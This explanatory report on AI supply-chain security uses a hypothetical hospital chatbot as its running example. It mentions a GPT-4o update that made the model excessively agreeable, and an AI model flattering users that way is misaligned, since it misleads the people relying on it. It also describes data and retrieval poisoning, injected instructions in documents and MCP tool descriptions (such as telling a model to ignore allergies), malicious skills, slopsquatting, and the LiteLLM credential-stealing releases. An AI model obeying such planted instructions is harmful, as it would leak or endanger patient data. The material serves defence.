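The medical software firm would come close to the riskiest conditions if it trained an adapter on practice questions written by another fine-tune of the same base model. If that fine-tune favoured one company's drugs, the adapter might pick up the preference even if the firm deleted every question that named a drug. The firm could reduce the risk by using a teacher model from an unrelated family. It should also add the teacher to the chatbot's lineage graph.

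### Labelling companies and other data vendors

AI developers also hire companies whose workers label images, write model answers or judge which of two answers is better. The medical software firm might use one to find doctors who can grade the chatbot's advice. Graders can make mistakes, and an attacker could try to get hired as one. Souly and colleagues raise this possibility but note that researchers know less about how practical it is than about poisoning web data.

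A vendor can also be careless with its customers' information. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, had kept project documents for customers such as Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked confidential, and outsiders could edit some of them. There was no sign that an attacker had done so. If someone changed the instructions for grading medical answers, honest graders would follow them, and their grades would all be wrong in the same way. The customer should keep its own copy of the instructions and compare it with the graders' copy.

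Spot checks are good at catching sloppy work. If 2% of a vendor's examples are wrong, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. Sabotage is harder to catch this way. If someone has hidden 250 poisoned examples among 100,000, a sample of the same size has only a 22% chance of including one, and the reviewer still has to recognise that it is poisoned.

Automatic checks may not do much better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most versions of these checks found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like normal, relevant training material. The firm can also add questions with known answers to each grader's work, which costs little and shows whose grades to review first.

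### Documents that the chatbot looks up

An attacker can manipulate a chatbot without affecting its training if the chatbot reads documents while it is running. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time after adding five false documents for each targeted question. A document can also contain instructions that the model mistakes for its user's, such as a line in a referral letter telling it to ignore the patient's allergies.

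Most published defences are filters that examine each document before it reaches the model, and many report almost perfect results. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that these results depend heavily on how researchers made the false documents. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of each false document, so a filter can succeed by looking for the question. Without this clue, a filter may still rank false documents as more suspicious than real ones, but its cut-off no longer separates the two. Of 21 published evaluations, at least eight used false documents with this clue, and five used false documents that could be identified by their length.

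Twelve of the evaluations also didn't report how many harmless documents the filter would block at the setting its makers recommended. A hospital needs that number, because a filter that wrongly blocked 5% of a 10,000-document database would hide 500 documents, perhaps including the guideline a doctor needed.

The hospital has more control over this database than over the training data. It can limit who adds documents, have a pharmacist approve every new guideline, and require the chatbot to cite the source document for each answer. Sheh and Geappen suggest that a hospital could also have the integrator restrict the chatbot to an approved list of sources. Mistakes in the database are also easier to fix, since deleting a false document removes it from all later searches, while removing its influence from a model's weights may require retraining.

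### Provenance records and licence audits

In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a standard for provenance records that covers a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. For images and video, Content Credentials attach a signed history to the file. Methods that track every change to a dataset since its creation are still under development, according to New Zealand's NCSC. Even a complete history doesn't show that the content is true, because the original data may be wrong, as when a doctor misplaces a decimal point. But the firm can use the history to find out whom to ask about an error and which other records from the same source to check.

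Dataset licences are often wrong or missing. The Data Provenance Initiative's first audit, in 2023, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources and compared the original licences with those on popular hosting sites. The sites left out the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. The firm should therefore look up the original licence for any dataset it plans to use in a product. The initiative's free search tool can help. As with models, even the original licence may list rights that its author couldn't grant.

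### Quarantine and filtering

New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to quarantine and scan outside data, much as they would a downloaded model. This protects their computers from files such as the malicious dataset that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. It doesn't make the data more accurate, so organisations also have to check for errors, duplicates and poisoned data.

Draganov and colleagues tested how well filters find poisoned data under conditions that strongly favoured the defender. They told a language model exactly how their attack worked and what it promoted, and had it remove suspicious answers. They also had a model rewrite every answer, and they trained a classifier on known poisoned examples. None of the 11 defences consistently stopped the attack, although some did stop older, cruder attacks.

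These results may understate how well filtering would work in practice. In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher, and the attack weakens as the share of clean data rises. Feng and colleagues also cite later work in which people and language models could often identify the hidden preference by reading the data. Noticing that a dataset is slanted is easier than finding every example that contributes to the slant, so the firm may do better to reject a suspicious supplier's whole dataset than to try to clean it.

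Another option is to train several models on different parts of the data and compare them. If the firm had four suppliers, it could train four small test models, each without one supplier's data. If the chatbot favoured one company's drugs, and so did every test model except the one trained without the second supplier's data, that supplier would be the likely source of the bias. New Zealand's NCSC warns that such methods are complicated and may cost too much for low-risk systems. They also work only if someone knows what behaviour to test for.

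A firm should store each supplier's data separately, whatever checks it uses. If a supplier reports a breach two years later, the firm can use its lineage graph to identify the models trained on that supplier's data and retrain them without it.

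## Securing software packages, agent tools and releases

A tampered software package can do harm sooner than a poisoned dataset, which is harmless until someone trains a model on it. The package can start stealing passwords as soon as a computer installs it, and many computers install new versions automatically. In March and October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI models. In October, LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version.

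### How a package reaches a machine

| Stage | What happens | What an attacker could do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Programmers write code and store it in a repository, usually on GitHub | Change the code from a stolen account | Two-factor login; approval by a second person |
| Build | A program turns the source code into an installable package | Add code that isn't in the repository | A signed record of how the build was done |
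| Registry | A site such as PyPI, the main one for Python, distributes the package | Upload a fake version with a stolen password | Signatures; short-lived upload permissions |
| Install | A computer downloads the package and its dependencies | Reach every computer that fetches the newest version | Lockfiles with hashes; a waiting period |

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, which is no help if an attacker calculated the hash. One of the malicious LiteLLM versions contained a list of its own files, and StepSecurity found that the list included the malicious file with a correct hash.

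A lockfile is useful because the user makes it in advance. It lists the exact version and hash of every package an application needs, including transitive dependencies, and the installer installs nothing else. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the output of `pip freeze`, which many programmers use for this purpose, isn't a lockfile because it contains versions but no hashes. A lockfile also doesn't show whether a package is malicious. If a programmer creates it on the day of an attack, it will keep the malicious version in place.

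A signature connects a file to whoever signed it. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Publishers traditionally kept the same private key for years, which gave thieves more time to steal it. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for a long-lived key. A person or an automated release system logs in and receives a signing certificate valid for about ten minutes. A public log records the signature, so a publisher can look for signatures it didn't make. PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature similarly replaces permanent upload passwords with short-lived ones.

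A large quantum computer could break the mathematics behind most of these signatures, which would let attackers forge them. Around the start of December 2026, US officials urged a faster switch to quantum-resistant methods, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced an item. The in-toto project defines a common format for these statements, with the item's hash, the type of claim and the claim itself. For example, a build service could attest that it made a package from a particular version of the source code at a particular time. A project's owner can also use in-toto to specify which steps a release must go through and who may do each one. A customer's software can then check that nobody skipped a step.

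SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines build levels from 0 to 3, which grade how far a customer can trust the record of how software was built.

| Level | What the producer must do | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Supply a record of how it built the package | Honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version; the record is easy to forge |
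| 2 | Use a hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | Use a service that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Most tampering during the build |

The build levels don't cover the security of the source code. If a programmer writes a dangerous flaw, a level 3 service will build it into the package and sign an accurate record of the build.

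### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

An application that uses the LiteLLM library can send questions to models from many companies without separate code for each. The hospital's integrator might use it to switch between the medical model and the general one. The library needs the access keys for every provider to do this, so an attacker who compromises it can get all of them at once, as *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out. LiteLLM is installed 15 to 20 million times in a typical week.

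The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code for weaknesses. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reports that LiteLLM's system always installed the newest version of the scanner without checking its hash. LiteLLM believes the attackers got the credentials they needed this way. Security tools are also dependencies, and they often have access to more secrets than the code they examine.

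On 24 March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release system and uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who reviewed only the repository would have found nothing wrong. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and any secrets in the computer's settings. It then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

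Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload until it blocked them. The first user report took 1 hour and 19 minutes to arrive. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, while an analysis described in Simon Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) found 46,996 in 46 minutes. These counts cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. PyPI's count works out to roughly 780 downloads a minute and the other to about 1,020. PyPI's longer window is safer for deciding who needs to investigate, since a customer who relied on LiteLLM's might wrongly conclude that an installation two hours after the upload was harmless.

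PyPI also used its count to estimate that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version rather than a fixed one. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, and the malicious versions were downloaded 780 times a minute. People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were protected because it fixed the version of each package. Many indirect users were not, because 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM accepted a range of versions that included the malicious ones.

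The number of victims is still uncertain. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. That is far below the number of downloads, probably because companies' automated systems fetch the same package many times a day.

### The October compromise

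LiteLLM rebuilt its release system within a week. It ran its security scans in isolation, moved releases to a separate repository, adopted Trusted Publishers and began signing its Docker images. It also planned to add SLSA build records. These were sensible responses to what happened in March, but in October an attacker took over the new release system instead of bypassing it.

The table combines Jensen and Wang's account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026) with the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Times are in UTC.

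| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes the master key to a tool for running AI agents. Staff notice and remove the file, but nobody revokes the key |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the tool and finds a GitHub access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account. With that token, the attacker steals two engineers' tokens |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections on the release system and points it at a copy of the code under "Berri-AI" instead of the genuine "BerriAI" |
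| 11:39–11:40 | The release system publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Docker images follow |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the release |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

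The package was available for about 1 hour and 44 minutes and the Docker images for 2 hours and 34 minutes. The images took longer to remove because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to them. Docker users had been safe in March, but this time anyone whose system fetched the image labelled "latest" could have received the malware.

The malware collected many of the same secrets as in March, along with browser passwords and the AI provider keys stored in LiteLLM's database, according to *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026). It also installed a program that checked every hour for new instructions. The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the computer, even one that didn't use LiteLLM, so removing LiteLLM from the application's code would not have stopped it.

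Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could use. Criminals can run models on such accounts at the owners' expense. By late October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but LiteLLM hasn't identified the October attacker.

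LiteLLM had 136 days to revoke the master key before the attacker used it. The agent tool also had far more access than it needed to propose code changes, because its token gave full control of every LiteLLM repository. The integrator could make the same mistake by giving the chatbot, which only has to look up records, an administrator's password for the admissions system.

Releases normally required approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that keeping the old rule might not have helped, because the owner's token could have switched it off. One token could override all the controls, so they had a common cause of failure, as two models on the same cloud do. LiteLLM had initially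 reported that the attacker got past "multiple independent security controls".

### What a valid signature shows

LiteLLM said its release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A customer who checked the signature would presumably have found it valid. The signature correctly showed that the release came from LiteLLM's system, but not that LiteLLM's engineers had intended to release it or that it was safe. The company has since replaced its signing key and has used Sigstore's short-lived certificates since 15 November. These certificates make a key harder to steal, but the October attacker didn't need to steal one because the release system signed the malicious version.

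The two attacks are a useful test of the safeguards available to customers.

| Safeguard | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| A lockfile made before the attack | Blocks the malicious versions | Blocks the malicious version |
| A three-day wait before installing new versions | Blocks them | Blocks it |
| A check that the release came from the official system | Could have raised an alarm if LiteLLM had already set up attestations | Finds nothing wrong |
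| A comparison of the package with the public source code | Reveals the added code | Reveals a difference, but also some harmless ones |

A build record might have exposed the October attack if it had listed the "Berri-AI" copy of the code and someone had noticed the extra hyphen. But even SLSA level 3 doesn't guarantee that a record lists everything the build fetched. A record that listed only the release repository would have looked normal.

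Comparing the package with its source would have been more reliable, though more work. Singh found that the package matched a slightly later version of the code than the one LiteLLM had labelled 1.107.0, apart from the malicious additions and five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in genuine releases. An automatic comparison that flagged every difference would therefore have flagged the genuine releases too, and customers might have learned to ignore it.

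The waiting period takes the least effort of these measures. PyPI suggests three days, and even one day would have been enough in both cases. Security companies examine new packages as they appear, so detecting malware doesn't depend entirely on other users installing it first. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a scanner for known flaws. Two popular updating tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default.

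Customers can also avoid a package by writing the code they need themselves. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, as well as of `mistralai`, the French AI company Mistral's Python library. LiteLLM, which connects its users to Mistral's models, was unaffected because it used its own code to connect to them instead of Mistral's library. Replacing a package this way isn't always practical, but it can be worthwhile when an application uses only a small part of a large library.

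### Signed models

In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry group that also oversees SLSA and Sigstore, published a specification for signing models. A model usually consists of several files, so the signing tool hashes each one and signs the list of hashes. If someone later replaces even a small file, such as one containing the chat template, signature verification fails. Publishers can sign with Sigstore or their own keys.

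Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and IBM supplies signatures with its Granite 4.0 models, but the hospital can't count on a typical model from a public hub being signed. If a model is signed, the hospital's technician has to check that the signature belongs to the expected developer. Whoever uploaded the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed it, and a program that checked only whether the signature was valid would have approved the file.

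With ordinary software, an outsider can check the publisher's account of how it made the package. Many open-source projects set up their builds so that the same source code always produces an identical file. Anyone can then repeat the build and compare hashes. If the October attacker had tampered with such a project, a customer who rebuilt the genuine source would have got a different hash from the published package's.

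This doesn't work for most models, because training the same model twice normally produces different weights. One reason is that computers round the results of their calculations. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but thousands of processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time. Training repeats such calculations an enormous number of times, and each step builds on the last, so small differences spread through the weights, and even one changed digit produces a completely different hash.

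The hospital could therefore confirm that it had received the file the medical software firm signed, but it would have to rely on the firm's own account of how it trained the model. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto also can't represent a lineage graph in which models have several parent models at different companies.

Repeating a training run exactly is possible in principle. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical results on different types of graphics chip by calculating with extra precision and recording how the first computer rounded certain numbers. But their largest model had 117 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a current chatbot. To repeat the training of a large model, an outsider would also need the training data, which developers often keep secret, and enough money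 to train the model again.

### Partial checks on training

Some steps in making a model are repeatable. Cesarano and Monperrus note that converting a model between file formats typically gives the same output each time. If the hospital's technician converts a pickle file to safetensors, a colleague can repeat the conversion on another computer with the same software and compare hashes. This check may also work for merging models by averaging their weights, and for simple kinds of compression. An outsider with the right files could therefore check the last two steps in the chatbot's lineage graph, the merge and the compression, but not the training before them.

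A checker can repeat the training and see whether the result is close enough to the supplied model. Suppose the medical software firm fine-tunes its model ten times with the same data, and the ten models answer between 89% and 93% of a set of dose questions correctly. If the model it supplied scores 84%, something probably went wrong, such as the use of an outdated dataset. But this check can miss a backdoored model, which could still score 91%.

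A stricter check is to repeat small pieces of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that developers save copies of the weights throughout training. A checker starts from one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next, and measures how far apart the results are. If a developer tampered with 10 of 1,000 pieces, a checker who repeated 50 at random would have about a 40% chance of picking at least one altered piece, using 5% of the computation needed for the full training. The checker would also have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023) later showed, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, that a dishonest developer can exploit this tolerance to fake the record.

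Secure hardware can help customers check how a model was trained without repeating the training. Some processors can run a program in a protected area designed to prevent even the computer's operator from changing it. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program. If the program also records the hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces, a customer can link a model to its training without seeing the data. However, the customer has to trust the chip's maker, and the protection is weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors, allowing them to forge such statements. A developer that trains a model on its own computers has the physical access this attack requires, so the statements would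 be more convincing if an independent cloud company ran the machines.

### Agent tools and skills

An agent's tools are software packages, so they carry the same risks as LiteLLM, and they add another because the agent reads text that comes with them. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools and describes each in ordinary language. The description becomes part of the model's input, and a malicious one can contain instructions such as "include the patient's full record with every request." Researchers call this tool poisoning. A scanner that looks for harmful code could miss it because the description contains no code.

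Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found ordinary security weaknesses in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. At that rate, an integrator who picked five servers at random would have about a 25% chance of getting at least one with signs of tool poisoning. Choosing well-known servers would lower that chance. An automatic scanner's warning doesn't prove that a server's author meant harm.

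A clean record doesn't guarantee that the next version will be safe. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that `postmark-mcp`, a server for sending email, had started secretly copying every message to its developer after 15 versions that worked normally. Koi's report came about a week after the malicious version's release, so waiting three days to install new releases wouldn't have protected customers. A lockfile would have kept them on a clean version until they chose to update. But lockfiles don't protect customers when the server runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier can change a tool without the customer installing anything. The integrator can store a copy of each tool's description and block the tool if the description changes, but this won't detect a change in what the tool does.

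The software that connects agents to their tools can also have flaws. In April 2026, OX Security published a warning about Anthropic's MCP development kit, which developers use to build such connections. One component of the kit ran any command it received. LiteLLM used this component in its product, where an attacker needed a valid access key to exploit the flaw. LiteLLM has since restricted the feature to administrators. Hundreds of other developers may build on the same kit, so each has to check how its own product uses it.

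Skills are simpler than MCP servers. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an agent loads for a particular job. Anyone who can write clear instructions can make one. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 skills from two online marketplaces and found at least one weakness in 26.1%. The odds of a weakness were about twice as high in skills that included programs as in those with only instructions. In 5.2% of skills, the problems were serious enough to suggest malicious intent.

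About 13% of the scanner's warnings were false, and it missed about 18% of the skills with weaknesses. If those rates held across the whole collection, the errors would almost cancel out, and the true share of skills with weaknesses would be about 27%.

The share of malicious skills can depend heavily on a few attackers. In February 2026, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the open-source agent OpenClaw, and identified 341 (12%) as malicious. Of these, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign, without which the share would have been about 0.2%. A marketplace could greatly reduce the problem by requiring publishers to prove who they are, which would make it harder for one attacker to upload hundreds of skills under different names.

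The hospital is safest with a short list of approved tools and skills. The integrator should read each one's instructions, lock it to a specific version, and give it an access key that works only for its own task. If the admissions tool can read only one patient's record at a time and can't send anything outside the hospital, a malicious update to it can do much less damage.

### Packages that don't exist

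AI models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker finds out which names a model tends to invent, publishes malware under one of them and waits for someone to install it.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 19.7% didn't exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names, far too many for registries to reserve in advance.

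An invented name is useful to an attacker only if the model produces it again for other people. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to invented names and reran each one ten times. In 43% of cases the model gave the same invented name all ten times, and in 39% it never repeated the name. An attacker could therefore find many of the most promising names by asking a model the questions a programmer would ask.

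These models are now old, and newer ones probably invent fewer names. But an agent may install many packages without anyone reading the list. If an agent invented 5.2% of its package names and its mistakes were independent, it would have about a 66% chance of choosing at least one nonexistent package in 20. At a tenth of that rate, the chance would still be about 10%.

There is evidence that people install packages published under names that language models invented. In 2024 Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, reported that a harmless, empty package he had published as `huggingface-cli`, a name that models often invented, had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The count doesn't show how many downloads came from people following a model's advice.

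Checking whether a package exists doesn't help once an attacker has published it, and neither do hashes and signatures, since the attacker's package can have both. The integrator could let its coding agents install only packages from an approved list, with a programmer reviewing each addition. The reviewer should look up the package on the website of the project it supposedly belongs to, because the model may repeat its mistake if asked whether the name is right.

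## Dependence on hosted models, cloud providers and chips

An approved list and a lockfile control the packages on the integrator's own computers, but not a hosted model that runs on another company's machines. That company can change the model, withdraw it or have an outage, and the hospital may have no say.

### Why a customer can't pin a hosted model

A customer can't pin a hosted model with a hash, because the provider keeps the file. The customer's software sends a request to a name such as `gpt-4o`, and the provider chooses the weights, system prompts, safety filters, serving software and chips used to answer it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports that providers often update these components without changing the public name. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI reversed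 it within four days, but the name stayed the same throughout. Researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

Some providers also offer dated snapshots, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, and describe them as fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis checked this using fingerprints, labels that OpenAI attached to each response to identify the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026, they collected 69,600 responses from six model names, four of them dated snapshots, keeping the prompt and settings the same. The responses from each name carried between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 19% of a name's responses.

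A new fingerprint doesn't show that the weights changed, because it could reflect a software update or a different kind of chip. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the fingerprint covers, and its newer interface omits the fingerprint. A customer who chooses a dated snapshot therefore has OpenAI's promise about the model but can't verify the model as they could verify a file.

### How an update breaks other parts

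An updated model may be better overall but still break a system built around the old one. Suppose the integrator's software looks for a line beginning with "Dose:" and sends the number after it to the pharmacist to check. If the updated model writes "The usual amount is 5 mg" instead, the software finds no dose to send, and the doctor may see a figure that nobody has checked. No file records that the software depends on the model's wording. The integrator can limit the damage by blocking any answer that isn't in the expected format.

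The retrieval database also depends on its embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. A search returns the passage whose numbers are closest to the question's. With lists of only two numbers, the old model might place a passage about the blood thinner warfarin at (0.9, 0.1) and one about visiting hours at (0.1, 0.9). If the new model places a question about warfarin at (0.2, 0.8), the search returns the passage about visiting hours. Both models may be good, but their numbers aren't comparable. If the new model's lists have a different length, the software will probably report an error, which is safer than a wrong result.

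Cesarano and Monperrus want AI systems to have the equivalent of a lockfile, recording which model, prompt, database and filters someone has tested together. The integrator could keep such a record today to help staff find the cause of a fault, but the provider could still stop running the recorded model.

### The GPT-4 study of 2023

The best-known evidence that hosted models change is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the study, they asked the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported, and many people concluded that it had become much less capable.

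All 500 numbers were prime, however. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always called a number prime, and the June version almost always called it composite. In most cases neither version did the necessary arithmetic, so the original test had mainly measured a change in how GPT-4 guessed.

Chen and colleagues then revised their study to use 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, but their composites were easier than the critics', who had excluded numbers with small factors. About two-thirds of composites in their range end in an even digit or a 5, which shows they aren't prime. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to score 84.0% overall. It could have done nearly that well on the composites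 by checking only the last digit, so the revised result doesn't show that GPT-4 lost much mathematical ability.

Its behaviour did change, though. The June version did not follow an instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer to the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. It also added text around the code it wrote, so the code no longer ran as delivered, even where the code may have been correct. Meanwhile, the cheaper GPT-3.5 improved on the prime test, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

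The critique distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour in response to a particular prompt. This is a fair criticism of how people read the study, but an integrator whose prompt has stopped working has a problem whichever of the two changed. Customers had some warning in this case because they could choose between the two versions, both dated snapshots, but OpenAI kept such snapshots for only a few months.

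### Fixed questions and statistical tests

The hospital's regular clinical questions are the simplest way to detect a change, but the prime test shows why they need to be chosen carefully. If every question concerned a dangerous combination of drugs, a model that began calling all combinations dangerous would get a perfect score. The set should therefore also include safe combinations and questions that the chatbot ought to decline.

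Small changes are hard to see in a total score. If each answer has an independent 95% chance of being right, the score on 100 questions will usually be between 91 and 99 even when nothing has changed. A drop in the true rate to 92% could easily go unnoticed. Comparing each answer with those from earlier months is more informative. If the chatbot has answered five particular questions correctly every month for a year and now gets all five wrong, the pharmacist has good reason to investigate, even if the total is within its usual range.

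A customer may also want to check whether a host is running the open-weight model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for this. The tester runs the published weights on a trusted computer, then collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both that copy and the host. The test compares the overall pattern of answers, because models choose words partly at random and two copies of the same model often give different answers.

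For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they match. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 20 positions on average, two from the host match in 22, and an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the host in 15. The distance between the two sources is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If both ran the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To check whether a distance of 12 could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates it. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles produce a distance of at least 12, chance is an unlikely explanation.

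In simulations, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then used it on 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company offers a model) that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The false-alarm rate was at most 1%, so less than one false alarm would be expected among the 31 endpoints. Each audit cost under $1. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection, and its code is public, so competitors can repeat the test.

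A different pattern of answers isn't necessarily worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. The method also can't confirm the identity of a closed model, because outsiders have no trusted copy to compare it with. They can only compare its current answers with its earlier ones.

### Cheaper tests for frequent use

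Using model equality tests to check every hour whether a hosted model has changed would cost about $146 a year per endpoint. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced this to 14 cents by using the probabilities that some providers return for possible next tokens. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and looked for lasting shifts in the probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, though most of the endpoints served such models.

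The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes. This is consistent with OpenAI often changing its serving setup without noticeably changing the answers, although the fingerprint study covered a later period. The researchers asked some providers about the suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Only 23% of endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts, returned the probabilities the method needs.

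*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only ordinary answers. It looks for short prompts that the model is equally likely to answer with either of two first words. Even a slight change to the model tends to make it favour one of them. If an unchanged model has a 50% chance of giving each word, three answers to the same prompt will all match 25% of the time. This will happen for all five prompts in a set only about 0.1% of the time, so 15 one-word answers can be enough to raise an alarm.

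The researchers used this method to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion parameters. Customers who hadn't read the notice were using a different model under the old name.

A dishonest provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this. The test first corrects for shifts that affect all the answers, which an honest provider's settings can cause, then counts individual answers that still look improbable for the advertised model. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and use the advertised model only for those. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore suggest that testers vary their accounts and locations and make their requests look like ordinary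 traffic.

None of these tests shows whether a change is dangerous. The integrator could run a cheap one every day and ask the pharmacist to repeat the clinical questions whenever it flags a change. The integrator should run the test directly on the hosted model, so that edits to the retrieval database don't set it off.

### Two accounts from a provider

Even a provider with full access to its models can take weeks to find a fault. In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company traced the complaints to three bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. Another corrupted some answers from 25 August onwards. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates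 code for a chip, and affected a smaller model for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. When bugs affected Claude's answers in 2025, the symptoms differed between chips, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. On 12 September, 18 days after the second bug began corrupting answers, the company reported in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand.

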